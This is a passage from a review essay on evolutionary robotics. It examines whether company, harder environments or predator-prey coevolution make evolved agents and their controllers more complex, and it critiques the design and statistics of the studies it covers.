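Neural entropy was higher in robots evolved in pairs than in robots evolved alone, F(1,36) = 6.55, and higher in robots with three neurons than in those with two, F(1,36) = 4.62. Both differences were significant at the 5 per cent level. An F value compares the differences between groups with the scatter within them, so a larger value makes chance a less likely explanation. The two factors did not interact significantly, so the study found no sign that the effect of pairing depended on the number of neurons.

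This study also removed a possible bias from the earlier ones, which had pooled four trials before calculating entropy. Paired robots started each trial at a different angle to each other, so their activity could differ from trial to trial. A solitary robot that hears nothing and starts each trial from the same neural state does exactly the same thing in all four. Its pooled record therefore contains a quarter as many distinct moments, which limits its entropy. In 2021 the researchers calculated entropy for each trial separately and averaged the results, and the pairs still had higher entropy.

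The researchers were most interested in comparing two-neuron robots in pairs with three-neuron robots alone. They found no significant difference (p = 0.79) and describe the two groups as comparable. The groups ended up close together because each had one of two advantages of similar size, a partner or a third neuron. With equal numbers of runs in every group, the ratio of the two effects is the square root of the ratio of their F values (6.55/4.62), or about 1.2, so a partner raised entropy slightly more than a third neuron did.

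A non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equal, though, and ten runs per group give only an imprecise estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the same F values includes a gap, in favour of either group, about as large as the average effect of having a partner. To show that the groups were equal, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how small a difference would be negligible, then do enough runs to rule out anything larger.

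They also used a second measure, embedding dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe what a system is doing from a record of just one of its variables. It works as follows:

1. Take the record of one neuron's state over time.
2. Pair each value with an earlier one, a fixed delay before it. Each pair is a point on a plane.
3. Look for false neighbours, which are points that lie close together only because the picture has too few dimensions. Adding another earlier value as a third coordinate moves them apart.
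4. Keep adding coordinates until few false neighbours remain. The number of coordinates is the embedding dimension.

A sine wave, for example, has an embedding dimension of 2. It passes through 0.5 twice in every cycle, once rising and once falling, so one value is not enough to tell which way the wave is moving. The value a quarter of a cycle earlier separates the two cases, because it is −0.87 when the wave is rising and 0.87 when it is falling.

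Unlike the entropy calculation, this method accounts for the order of events, and evolution did not select for it. Two-neuron robots interacting with their partners had a higher average embedding dimension than three-neuron robots that had evolved alone. When the researchers tested the paired robots in isolation, the average fell below their number of neurons. As in the 2019 entropy result, the additional complexity lasted only as long as the interaction.

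The evidence is thin because it comes from one neuron in one trial for the best robot of each run, and because the researchers report averages without a significance test. Embedding dimension is also an imperfect guide to the number of independent variables involved. Two neurons alone could produce a simple repeating loop, but the loop may cross itself when plotted on a plane from delayed values, and it would then need a third coordinate.

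The solitary robots in this study again heard nothing. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues call this condition unrealistically impoverished and accept that richer input could explain the advantage of the pairs. They cite their ghost-evolved robots from 2020 as evidence that a partner can raise neural complexity without responding. They say they did not aim to exclude other causes. The 2021 result therefore supports a difference between robots evolved with a partner and robots evolved in silence. The effect of a partner's responses has to be judged mainly from the 2020 study, where the evidence is mixed.

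### Unfamiliar partners, decoys and mismatched speeds

In all of these entropy experiments, a robot met only the partner it had evolved with. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues acknowledge that a small brain might not be enough for a robot with several less predictable partners. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo examined what happens when robots that evolved together meet strangers. The task requires two robots, so the study has none evolved alone for comparison, but it shows how far a skill evolved with a partner carries over to new ones.

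The task, called perceptual crossing, comes from experiments with people. Two robots move along a ring 600 units round. Each can meet the other robot, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that copies the other robot's movements from some distance away. All three feel the same to its single sensor. The robots have to find each other and stay together, and their score in each trial is

f = 1 − (d − 2)/298

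where d is their average distance apart in the second half of the trial. Robots that stay within sensor range, 2 units, score 1. Two robots that ignore each other will be about 150 units apart on average, which gives a score of about 0.5.

During evolution, each robot's partner was its clone, with an identical controller. Merritt and colleagues ran evolution 100 times each with controllers of two, three and four neurons. They tested every candidate from 78 pairs of starting positions, with and without the shadows and the fixed objects, so that robots could not succeed by using these as landmarks. Of the 300 final controllers, 34 scored above 0.99. When the researchers retested the controllers from 36,000 starting positions, with a finer time step and longer trials, 26 still scored above 0.99.

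Under the controller they analysed in most detail, the robot moves one way round the ring while its sensor is off. It reverses when it makes contact and again when it loses contact, so it passes back and forth over whatever it has found. It soon loses the shadow. It crosses the fixed object a few times before the pattern breaks down. If it meets a partner that is also reversing, the pattern continues indefinitely. Here too the activity lasts only because the partner responds, and in this case it serves a purpose.

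Many of the controllers did less well with partners they had not evolved with. When the researchers paired the successful three-neuron controllers with one another, they averaged 0.779, with scores from 0.478 to 1. The four-neuron controllers averaged 0.841, with scores from 0.511 to 1. Most pairs either found each other reliably or failed almost completely. One pair scored 1 with the robots on their original sides of the ring and 0.673 when they swapped sides. Merritt and colleagues found that the genetic distance between two robots did not predict how well they did together.

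These robots had evolved with clones, so their successes with unfamiliar partners are evidence of some general social ability. The failures show that a perfect score with a familiar partner can depend on habits that work only with that partner. The high-entropy pairs, whose partners were just as fixed, may also depend on such habits, but nobody has tested them with swapped partners.

Merritt and colleagues also tested one three-neuron robot with a decoy, an object that moved back and forth at a set frequency and amplitude and could not respond. At a range of settings, the robot kept crossing the decoy as if it were a partner. A robot can therefore pass a test of mutual interaction without being able to detect whether the other party is responding. The settings that produced this behavior did not include the robot's own usual frequency and amplitude, so it was not simply recognizing movement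 like its clone's. The researchers do not know whether a decoy could also fool the other successful robots.

In *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions* (2025), Severino, Winkler and Barwich asked how quickly a partner has to respond. They evolved three-neuron robots on the same task 1,000 times, and 111 of the resulting controllers passed the stricter tests. They then kept one robot at its normal speed and slowed or sped up the other, including its neurons. The robots they analysed could tolerate a partner up to about ten times faster or slower than the one they had evolved with, but the interaction broke down beyond that range.

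The breakdown affected the two robots differently. The slower robot replied too late for the faster one, whose neural activity followed almost the same course as with the fixed object. The faster robot had gone before the slower one could react, and the slower one's activity resembled its response to a shadow. Severino and colleagues found that each robot was treating the other as an object, although both were live and able to respond. A live partner that responds at the wrong speed can therefore have much the same effect as one that does not respond at all.

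## Group living and difficult surroundings as rival causes of complexity

The solitary discs in the pair experiments had nothing to sense on their empty plane, whereas a robot alone on rough ground has the terrain to deal with. If rough ground produces as much complexity as company does, the case that company causes complexity is weaker. Some researchers have evolved lone agents in physical worlds of increasing difficulty, while others have kept the world the same and changed the size of the group.

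### Bodies evolved alone on harder ground

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies of simulated creatures that never met one another. Each body has a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs on motorized hinges. Mutations add or remove limbs and change their length, density or joints. A new creature inherits only its parent's body. It starts with a random controller and learns to use the body by reinforcement learning over 5 million time steps. Its fitness is its performance at the end of training.

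To choose a parent, the computer draws four creatures at random from a population of 576 and copies the body of the fittest, with a mutation. It then removes the oldest creature in the population. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies, or about ten generations. The researchers evolved creatures in three worlds:

- **Flat terrain:** The creature has to travel as far forward as it can.
- **Variable terrain:** The goal is the same, but hills, steps and rubble block the way, in a new random order each time.
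- **Manipulation in variable terrain:** The creature has to cross the same kinds of obstacle and push a small box to a target.

The box is the closest thing to another agent in these worlds. It moves when the creature pushes it, but it has no controller and cannot adapt.

To test whether harder worlds produce more capable bodies, the researchers took the ten best bodies from each world and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, including running back and forth between two points, crossing a field of obstacles, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing world did better than flat-terrain bodies on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from variable terrain without a box did better than flat-terrain bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, and about the same as them on the two that involved moving an object. When the researchers cut the training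 to 1 million steps, bodies from both harder worlds did significantly better than flat-terrain bodies on every task.

Some of these tasks resembled the harder worlds, especially pushing a box up a slope. But others, such as running back and forth, took place on flat ground, where the flat-terrain bodies should have had an advantage. This makes a general benefit more believable. However, the evidence is less extensive than it looks, because the 50 results for each world used in the statistical tests came from only ten bodies, trained five times each, and from three evolutionary runs.

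Creatures from all three worlds had similar masses and about 16 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements), so the harder worlds did not produce bodies with more moving parts. A larger share of the bodies from the harder worlds could stand with their motors off, and in the new tasks these creatures used less energy per unit of reward. Gupta and colleagues think such bodies are easier to control, which would explain why they help with unfamiliar tasks.

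Stable, efficient bodies would also explain why the creatures evolved to learn faster. Over ten generations, the time they needed to reach a set level of performance fell by half, although selection took no account of learning speed. One eighth-generation creature matched the final score of its first-generation ancestor in a fifth of the time. A stable, efficient body learns faster at the beginning and scores higher at the end, so selecting for high final scores also favors fast learning.

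The creatures from the harder worlds did better on new tasks without ever interacting with other creatures, but the experiment doesn't show whether such interaction would have helped further. Gupta and colleagues suggest multi-agent worlds as future work. Nair, Shafiee and Wong (2023) tried a simple version in *DARLEI*, letting creatures with identical bodies collide while they learned. They report limited diversity across generations and propose evolving different bodies together next.

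### When difficulty makes controllers smaller

Gupta and colleagues gave every creature the same kind of controller, so their results cannot show whether a harder world favours more complex controllers. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, using very small networks of logic gates. Each network controlled a single animat, or artificial animal, in a game like Tetris, where it had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. The researchers measured each network's integrated information (Φ), which is roughly how much the network does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. A network made of independent modules has a Φ of zero.

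According to the summary in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015), networks evolved on games that required more memory had higher Φ and more internal mechanisms. Albantakis and Tononi add that highly integrated networks did better than modular ones because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections. So a harder task can make a solitary agent's controller more complex, at least when complexity carries no penalty.

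Animals need a lot of energy to maintain a large brain. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals cope with changing conditions. The expensive brain hypothesis adds that a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or spends less on other organs. These hypotheses can make conflicting predictions about the same environment, because conditions that make a large brain useful may also make it hard to get enough energy to maintain one.

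In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025) evolved solitary agents on a grid of 20 × 20 squares with ten edible and ten poisonous items, which differed in colour. An agent gained 1 unit of energy for each edible item it ate and lost 1 for each poisonous item. Each 100-step episode had one, two, three or four seasons, with new food colours in each season. Evolution set the structure and initial connection strengths of each agent's neural network, and the agent then learned for 1,000 episodes before the researchers measured its fitness.

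In half of the experiments, every agent paid 0.01 units of energy per step. In the other half, the payment depended on the size of the network:

cost per step = 0.01 × N / 254

N is the number of connections plus the number of neurons outside the input layer, and 254 is its value at the start of evolution. An agent whose network has doubled in size loses 2 units per episode instead of 1, so it has to find one more edible item to make up the difference. Adding one connection increases the loss by only about 0.004 units per episode.

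The number of seasons made no significant difference to network size unless larger networks used more energy. In that case, networks in the four-season world ended up smaller than those in worlds with one or two seasons. Agents also found less food when there were more seasons. Heesom-Green and colleagues estimate that four seasons reduced net intake by about 3.6 items per episode compared with one season, and that each one-item reduction was associated with a network about 14.5 connections or neurons smaller, which together imply a reduction of about 52. The researchers conclude that the changing seasons limited network size by reducing the energy available to support it, as the expensive brain hypothesis predicts.

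Food and network size could also be associated because larger networks find more food. But the penalty on network size made networks smaller in all four worlds without significantly reducing the amount of food the agents found. Much of the network growth in the experiments without the penalty therefore seems to have been of little use, which is another reason not to treat network size as a measure of ability.

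The seasons were also a weak test of flexibility. Each run used eight colours, four always edible and four always poisonous, so an agent that had learned all eight would not need to know which season it was in. The networks also had no feedback connections, so they could not remember recent events within an episode. The seasons mainly added colours to learn, whereas the Tetris-like games became harder by requiring memory.

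Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026), in *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, made some of the changes unpredictable. In this version, the computer chose new food colours each time the season changed, so agents had to relearn them during their lifetimes. All agents incurred a penalty for larger networks. Some evolved in a four-season world from the start, while others evolved first in a static world and then moved to four seasons, either suddenly or gradually.

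Under unpredictable seasons, the agents that began in a static world evolved larger networks and found more food than those that did not begin there. They did so despite spending fewer generations in the changing world, since both groups evolved for 1,100 generations in total. Under predictable seasons, only the agents that moved suddenly from the static world had significantly larger networks, and they found no more food than the others.

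The researchers conclude that large networks arise mainly in stable conditions and later help agents cope with change. However, network size hardly rose over the generations in the static world (the correlation was 0.037) and fell in the changing worlds, so the static world seems to have preserved large networks more than it created them. Either way, a complex agent in a difficult world did not necessarily become complex because of the difficulty.

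A group-living robot could have a large controller because social life requires one, because the group finds enough energy to support it, or because its ancestors already had one. *The Cost of Big Brains in Groups* (Nagar, Furman and Nitschke, 2019) tested the social brain hypothesis by evolving robot teams on tasks of varying difficulty, with and without a penalty for neural complexity. The study examined when complexity evolves without harming the team's performance. This design can separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of the penalty, but measuring the effect of teammates would also have required robots that evolved alone.

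### The same task in groups of different sizes

Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2018), in *How swarm size during evolution impacts the behavior, generalizability, and brain complexity*, kept the physical world the same and evolved animats either alone or in groups of 18, 36, 54 or 72. The world is a 32 × 32 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gate. An animat scores 1 point for going through the gate, then cannot score again for 100 time steps. It loses 0.075 points for each step it spends on the same square as another animat. A trial lasts 500 steps, so the highest possible score is about 5, and 14 steps of collision cancel out one crossing.

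Each animat has a Markov Brain, a network of nodes that are either on or off. It has eight nodes:

- Two are sensors. One detects a wall in the square ahead, and the other detects another animat there.
- Four are hidden nodes, which can serve as memory.
- Two are motors. The animat moves forward when both are on, turns when one is on and stays still when both are off.

Logic gates connect the nodes. Each gate reads the states of up to four nodes, looks up that combination in a table and sets the states of other nodes for the next time step. For example, a gate could switch on only the left motor whenever the wall sensor and one of the hidden nodes are both on, so the animat turns left at some walls but not others. Evolution changes the tables and which nodes each gate reads and sets.

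The members of a group were clones, so evolution searched the same kind of genome at every group size, unlike in the pair experiments. Fischer and colleagues also calculated fitness from one randomly chosen animat per trial, over 30 trials. Averaging over the whole group would have given larger groups more reliable scores. They ran evolution 30 times for each group size, with 10,000 generations per run.

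Fitness was highest in the solitary animats and fell as groups grew, because other animats got in the way. The task did not require cooperation. The researchers then tested the animats in groups of many sizes, from one to 72. Averaged over these sizes, the animats evolved in groups of 36 did best, followed by those from groups of 18, but the difference between the two was not significant. The animats evolved alone did badly in groups. They kept driving into other animats, and they moved, turned and stopped in the same proportions however crowded the world was. The animats from groups of 36 adjusted these proportions the most.

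This is good evidence that evolving in groups made the animats' behaviour more flexible in groups, but weaker evidence that it increased their general ability. The solitary animats' sensor for other animats never switched on while they evolved, so selection could not favour any particular response to the signals they received in the crowded tests. When the animats from groups of 36 worked alone, they did not match the solitary ones. A fairer test of general ability would have put both kinds of animat in an unfamiliar maze.

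Evolving in groups also seems to have narrowed the range of solutions. Most successful groups followed the walls, stopping and starting as they met other animats. Only solitary animats evolved clearly different strategies that reached high fitness. A single group-evolved animat therefore varied its behaviour more with its circumstances, but successful strategies differed more between separate runs of solitary evolution. Whether group evolution makes behaviour "richer" depends on whether we count the responses of one animat or the strategies that evolve across runs.

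The researchers measured brain complexity by the size of the largest strongly connected component, a simpler measure than Φ. This component is the largest set of nodes in which every node can influence every other, directly or through other nodes. If node A influences B, B influences C and C influences A, the three form a component of size 3. Without the connection from C to A, the largest component has size 1. Sensors receive no feedback in these animats, so the maximum is 6 (the four hidden nodes and both motors). The measure indicates how much of the network could take part in feedback and memory, but not what the network computes.

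The animats from groups of 36 had the largest components on average, and those that evolved alone or in groups of 72 had significantly smaller ones. If difficulty alone produced complexity, the groups of 72 should have had the most complex brains, since they had the lowest fitness. Fischer and colleagues suggest that an animat in a dense crowd detects others so often that it can use them for orientation. They think the solitary animats had simpler brains because their world was comparatively simple. If so, a more complicated building might have had the same effect as a medium-sized group.

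The design cannot separate the effect of group living from that of difficult surroundings, because adding animats to the grid also adds moving obstacles. Fischer and colleagues could have separated them by evolving a single animat among objects that moved, triggered its second sensor and carried the same collision penalty, but did not respond to it. These objects would serve the same purpose as the ghost partner in the pair experiments.

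### Clones of solitary agents placed together

The members of each group in that study evolved together. In *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (2024), Takata, Maruyama and colleagues evolved agents alone and put them with others only in the tests. Each agent has a circular body with six chemical sensors. Its neural network has 82 connection weights and two neurons that carry information from one time step to the next, which gives it a simple memory. During evolution, the agent moves around a square field with five patches of a chemical that slowly evaporates. Its fitness is the total amount of chemical it encounters.

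Every ten generations, the researchers put 1,024 clones of the best agent in a field of the same size. They replaced the patches with chemical trails that the clones laid as they moved. The clones' combined area is more than three times that of the field, so their bodies must overlap, and they influence one another through the chemical rather than by blocking one another's movement.

The lone agents first learned to climb towards the centre of a patch, and they kept this ability for the rest of the 2,000 generations. The behaviour of their clones in groups kept changing:

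| Generation | Behaviour of the group | Chemical collected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agents move in straight lines | Little |
| 100 | Some agents stay in one area while others roam, which resembles an ant colony | Moderate |
| 500 | Agents gather in clusters, where most of them stay still | Highest |
| 1,000 and later | Clusters grow slightly and keep moving | Falls to about the level of generation 100 |

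The clones had identical networks, so the differences between them came from their positions and their recent experience. These differences may require memory. When the researchers replaced the clones with agents that followed a fixed rule and had no internal state, the agents did not divide into different types.

These agents behaved in varied ways in groups, although none of their ancestors had ever met another agent. An experimenter who saw only the groups at generation 100 might wrongly assume that selection for group life had produced the division between stayers and roamers. Studies that measure robots only in groups are open to the same mistake.

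Movement was most diverse around generation 100, but the groups collected the most at generation 500, when most agents stood still. Agents at generation 500 still differed in how much they collected, because some were in larger clusters than others.

The later decline is harder to explain. In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, the journal version published in 2026, Takata, Tang and colleagues attribute it to a weaker link between the agents' sensors and motors, and conclude that incentives for individual variation worked against the interests of the group. The measurements in the 2024 version do not fit this explanation well. They measured the link by mutual information, which is how much an agent's sensor readings reveal about its motor outputs. In the run they describe in detail, the link was weakest around generation 500, when the group did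 best. Over the later generations of ten runs, groups with a weaker link tended to collect more, with an average correlation of −0.41.

Takata and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2024. Once the lone agents could hardly improve, many changes to their networks made no difference to their fitness. Such changes could build up by chance, and some happened to make the agents perform worse in groups. This explanation is more convincing because selection acted only on lone agents, so it could not remove changes that harmed the group. The researchers could test it by selecting on the group's score from generation 500 onwards and seeing whether the decline still happened.

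### Has anyone varied both?

*Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents* (Charterton, Borg and Ekárt, 2026) comes closest to varying both social and physical conditions. The researchers evolved populations of 30 to 70 agents that searched a field for food and avoided poison. They varied the number of items in the field and the ratio of food to poison, which ranged from 1:1 to 2:1. Each agent carried a light that was brighter when the agent had more energy, so hungry agents could in principle learn to follow well-fed ones. The researchers gave the agents ten combinations of information, some about the nearest item, some about other agents and some about both. They ran evolution 20 times for each combination of conditions, for a total of 20,000 runs.

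Success was measured by how often a population became fit enough for its agents to sustain themselves. This happened more often when there was more food relative to poison, and somewhat less often as the number of agents grew. Populations succeeded most often when agents had information only about food and poison. They succeeded less often when agents also had information about other agents, and almost never when agents had information only about one another.

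The task was too easy to show any benefit from company. Among agents with information only about items, between 9 and 11 per cent of successes came in the first generation, before any evolution had taken place. A network that linked the position of the nearest item directly to the motors was enough to succeed. Extra inputs gave evolution more connections to get right without helping the agents. Charterton and colleagues conclude that social information is unlikely to become useful where simpler ways of surviving are available. They also cite a 2020 study by Borg and Channon, in which social information helped agents that could not learn during their lifetimes, but only until the environment became too difficult to survive in. Together, the two studies suggest that company may help most at intermediate physical difficulty, but neither tested this directly.

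Charterton and colleagues had no condition in which agents evolved alone, and their agents ignored each other when they met. The number of agents in the field was also the number of candidates for selection, so a larger group meant a wider evolutionary search as well as more competition for food. They measured success at finding food, which is weak evidence of how complex the agents became.

| Study | Company | Physical world | Varies both? |
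|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | None | Three worlds of increasing difficulty | No |
| Albantakis and colleagues | None | Block-catching games of increasing difficulty | No |
| Heesom-Green and colleagues, 2025 | None | One to four seasons, with and without a cost for network size | No |
| Heesom-Green and colleagues, 2026 | None | Static at first or changing throughout, with predictable or unpredictable seasons | No |
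| Nagar and colleagues | Teams throughout | Tasks of graded difficulty, with and without a cost for neural complexity | No |
| Fischer and colleagues | Evolved alone or in groups of 18 to 72 | The same two rooms | No |
| Takata and colleagues | Evolved alone, tested in groups of 1,024 | Chemical from patches when alone, from other agents in groups | Yes, but always together |
| Charterton and colleagues | 30 to 70 agents, with or without information about one another | Different amounts of food and poison | Yes, but no agents evolved alone |

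A direct comparison would need at least four conditions: evolving alone or together, in an easy or a hard world. Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues used this kind of design in 2021 to vary both company and the number of neurons. In the two-room world, experimenters could add walls and dead ends for half of the animats, then test them all in a building where none had evolved. If company helped only in the simple building, complicated surroundings could probably take its place. If it helped equally in both, other animats would be contributing something that walls do not.

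## Predator and prey robots evolved against each other

The animats in the two-room world got in one another's way, but none scored points by making another fail. Between predators and prey, one side's success is the other's failure. According to the arms-race argument, this should drive both towards better and more complex behaviour. But experiments with simulated and physical robots have shown that opponents can keep changing without improving, so researchers have had to find ways to recognize and encourage real progress.

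### Creatures that competed for a block

Karl Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* is a video of work from 1994, in which simulated creatures made of jointed blocks evolved both their bodies and their controllers. In the contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. Leaving aside an adjustment for creatures that touched the cube, each one's score was

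f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

where d₁ is its own final distance from the cube and d₂ is its opponent's. A creature that finished 1 unit away while its opponent finished 3 units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. Most runs had two species, and every creature faced the best member of the other species from the generation before.

The creatures evolved a wide range of tactics. Some pinned their opponent down or covered the cube with their bodies. Others knocked the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other. Most creatures behaved the same way whatever their opponent did, but a few could follow the cube when it moved.

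Sims did not include an isolation condition. He explains that the creatures in the video came from many independent simulations, which selected them for swimming, walking, jumping, following or competing for the cube. A swimmer that evolved alone had a different task from a creature that evolved to compete for the cube, so comparing them doesn't show what competition added. A fairer comparison would have been to evolve some creatures to reach a cube with no opponent present and then enter them in the contest.

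The scores could not measure the creatures' improvement either, because two opponents' scores always add up to 2, however skilful they both are.

### Two small robots in a walled arena

Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, set out to discover when arms races arise between robots. They used the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in a square arena 47 centimetres wide with white walls. Predator and prey each had eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back, but they differed in other ways:

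| | Predator | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 80 mm per second | 160 mm per second |
| How it detects its opponent | Camera with a 36-degree view, plus infrared sensors | Infrared sensors only, with a range of 3–4 cm |
| Numbers set by evolution | 32 | 22 |

The controllers had no interneurons. The sensors connected directly to two motor units, which also fed back on themselves and each other.

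Each species had a population of 100 and evolved for 100 generations. Every robot had ten trials, one against the best opponent from each of the ten previous generations. If the predator touched the prey within 50 seconds, it scored 1 and the prey scored 0. Otherwise the scores were reversed. The best 20 robots of each species then produced five mutated offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran this experiment ten times in simulation. They also repeated it with real robots and saw no significant difference in performance or in how the populations changed, although real-world noise eliminated some fragile strategies.

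### How four strategies form a cycle

In all ten runs, the robots kept returning to the same few kinds of behaviour. The predators either chased the prey or lay in wait for it, and the prey either kept still or drove around fast. These strategies form a cycle:

1. The predators chase (A) while the prey stay still, often near a wall (B). A beats B, because the prey cannot sense a predator that approaches from certain directions.
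2. The prey switch to driving fast around the arena (C). C beats A, because the prey are twice as fast as the predators.
3. The predators switch to watching from roughly one place and attacking when the prey comes close (D). D beats C, because fast-moving prey often drive within reach.
4. The prey go back to staying still (B). B beats D, because neither robot approaches the other.
5. The predators go back to chasing (A), and both sides are where they started.

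Each switch requires only a small genetic change, so evolution can return to an old strategy more easily than it can produce a better one. The prey usually switched first. In the most successful run, fast driving appeared among the prey in generation 21 and disappeared 15 generations later. It came back in generation 58 and again in generation 98.

The diagram simplifies the process. Each strategy had many variants, none of them won every time, and a population could contain several at once. Some prey also evolved to combine the two approaches, circling while they waited and then driving off fast when they sensed a predator. This strategy could in principle have defeated both chasers and ambushers, but the prey's bodies limited how far it could improve. They had no sensors covering the sides of their rear, so they sometimes noticed a predator too late.

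### Local, historical and global progress

Each switch in the cycle improves a robot's performance against its current opponent, yet the robots end up no better than they began. Miconi and Channon therefore distinguish three kinds of progress in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*. Miconi (2007) suggests in *The Road to Everywhere* that much of the confusion about co-evolution comes from mixing them up.

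| Kind of progress | Newer robots do better than their predecessors against | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents | Matches with opponents from recent generations |
| Historical | Opponents from earlier generations | Matches with champions from all earlier generations |
| Global | All possible opponents | Matches with champions from later generations or, better, from separate runs |

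Natural selection acts only on local progress. To measure the other two kinds, Nolfi and Floreano devised the master tournament, in which the best robot of each generation plays the best opponents of every generation. A robot's success against opponents from later generations gives some indication of global progress, because it did not evolve against them.

The four-strategy cycle shows why this is useful. Suppose it takes four generations, in which the prey hide, run, run and hide. A chasing predator beats the two hiders and loses to the two runners, while an ambusher beats the runners and loses to the hiders. Every predator therefore beats half of the prey, so the tournament scores stay flat even though each new strategy succeeded when it appeared. Nolfi and Floreano found much the same in their data. Some runs improved for a while and then suddenly declined, and the average over ten runs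 did not rise.

In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon used a tournament to examine how such losses happen. They recreated Sims's cube contest, ran it for 500 generations and compared the champions of about every tenth generation. In one run, a champion from around generation 110 could beat every sampled opponent from the other species, including those from later generations. A creature that did better against the current opponent still replaced it. The other species then evolved a strategy that beat the new creature but would have lost to the old champion.

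A perfect record within one run can also be misleading. When Miconi and Channon tested champions against opponents from a second run as well, one population did poorly even though some of its members had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run. Another population did much better, although none of its champions had a perfect record in its own run. An arms race can produce robots that are good mainly at beating the line of opponents they evolved against.

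### Keeping an archive of past champions

Repeatedly testing a population against old opponents can stop it from losing the ability to beat them. In a champion archive, or "Hall of Fame", the computer saves the best robot of every generation and draws opponents from the whole collection. Nolfi and Floreano ran their experiment ten more times with this change. Each robot still faced ten opponents, but the computer picked them at random from all previous generations.

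Tournament scores now rose steadily and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same types of strategy as before, but evolution refined these strategies instead of replacing them. In matches between the two sets of robots, those evolved with the archive tended to do better, though by less than expected from their tournament scores.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. The prey could then refine a strategy instead of abandoning it, and both species improved over the generations even without an archive. Adding the archive further raised their scores in tournaments against past opponents from the same run. But when robots evolved with the archive faced robots evolved without it, those evolved without it tended to win, although the results varied a lot between runs.

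This weakness gets worse as the archive grows. About five of a robot's ten opponents come from the last ten generations at generation 20, but only about one does by generation 100. Most of the opponents are then robots that have stopped evolving, so selection depends little on the current arms race. Miconi and Channon call this "ossification" and point out that it ties selection to the history of a single run.

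Researchers still use archives of past opponents to prevent cycling. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), for example, large language models evolve programs that fight one another in the computer game Core War, and each new program faces all the previous champions. The researchers then test the evolved programs against ones designed by people, which indicates general ability better than testing them against the archive would.

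Richer physical surroundings might also make cycling less likely. A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles needs that skill whatever its opponent does, so a sudden change of strategy is less likely to succeed if the robot loses the skill. Nolfi and Floreano tested this by evolving robots without the extra camera in five arenas, some with obstacles. Some runs improved significantly, but the average rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations.

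### Evolution against an opponent that never changes

Nolfi and Floreano compared co-evolution with evolution against a fixed opponent, but they did not evolve robots alone. They took the best prey from each co-evolutionary run and evolved new predators against it from scratch for 100 generations. They also evolved new prey against the best predators. If the new robots failed, co-evolution would have produced robots that evolution against a fixed opponent could not match.

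In the experiments described so far, the new robots reached perfect or nearly perfect scores against the fixed champions, including champions from the runs with better cameras or varied arenas. Even a champion that could beat many opponents had some weakness that a specialist could exploit.

The researchers then made the problem harder by replacing the cameras with light sensors, putting a lamp on each robot and using a larger arena with 13 obstacles. Most of the co-evolved prey now fled only when the predator was about 10 centimetres away, which drew the slower predator into a chase it had little chance of winning. Predators evolved against these prey caught them less than 15 per cent of the time in eight of the ten runs. The best co-evolved predators caught the best co-evolved prey at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of the ten runs.

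The fixed prey were too good for the first generation of predators. Almost every predator scored zero, so selection had almost no differences in score to act on. The first co-evolved predators, in contrast, had met prey as inexperienced as they were.

This is good evidence that an evolving opponent can provide a useful sequence of problems, but it doesn't show that only an opponent can provide one. An experimenter could have started with slow prey and gradually made them faster, or given predators some credit for getting close. Co-evolution also didn't help both species, because prey evolved against a fixed predator learned to escape it very well. The test involved one opponent at a time, so it did not measure whether the co-evolved robots had a wider range of abilities.

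Conversely, a learner can stop improving once it has mastered a fixed opponent. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), which used reinforcement learning, one side's strategies soon stopped developing when the other side no longer adapted.

The success of specialists led Nolfi and Floreano to question whether cycling is always a failure. If every strategy has a simple counter-strategy, no robot can be good against all opponents. A population may then do best with simple strategies that it can change quickly. Nolfi and Floreano speculated that long periods of cycling might eventually favour robots that can switch strategies within their lifetimes, but did not test this here.

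Behaviour can also change without becoming more complex. Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, studied predators and prey among digital organisms, which are computer programs that reproduce and mutate. The populations explored strategies that differed in behaviour but were similarly complex. As the title indicates, the researchers nevertheless credit these "strategy chases" with promoting intelligence in the prey. Competition may therefore have benefits even when complexity does not grow.

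### Filtering out short-term improvements

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, tried to remove the changes that cause cycling. They call a change opportunistic if it helps a robot against its current opponents but makes it worse against others. Their generalist algorithm detects such changes by setting some opponents aside for testing, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on data left out of its training.

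Their simulated robots were more capable than the Kheperas of 1998. They had cameras that could see in every direction, and evolution set 442 numbers in each controller, which included ten interneurons. Predators scored more for catching the prey quickly and prey for surviving longer, with the two scores adding up to 1. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Create populations of 80 predators and 80 prey. Start by evolving the predators while the prey stay fixed.
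2. Sort the 80 prey into ten groups of eight, according to how well they do against each predator. Choose the best prey from each group as a training opponent. The other 70 are validation opponents.
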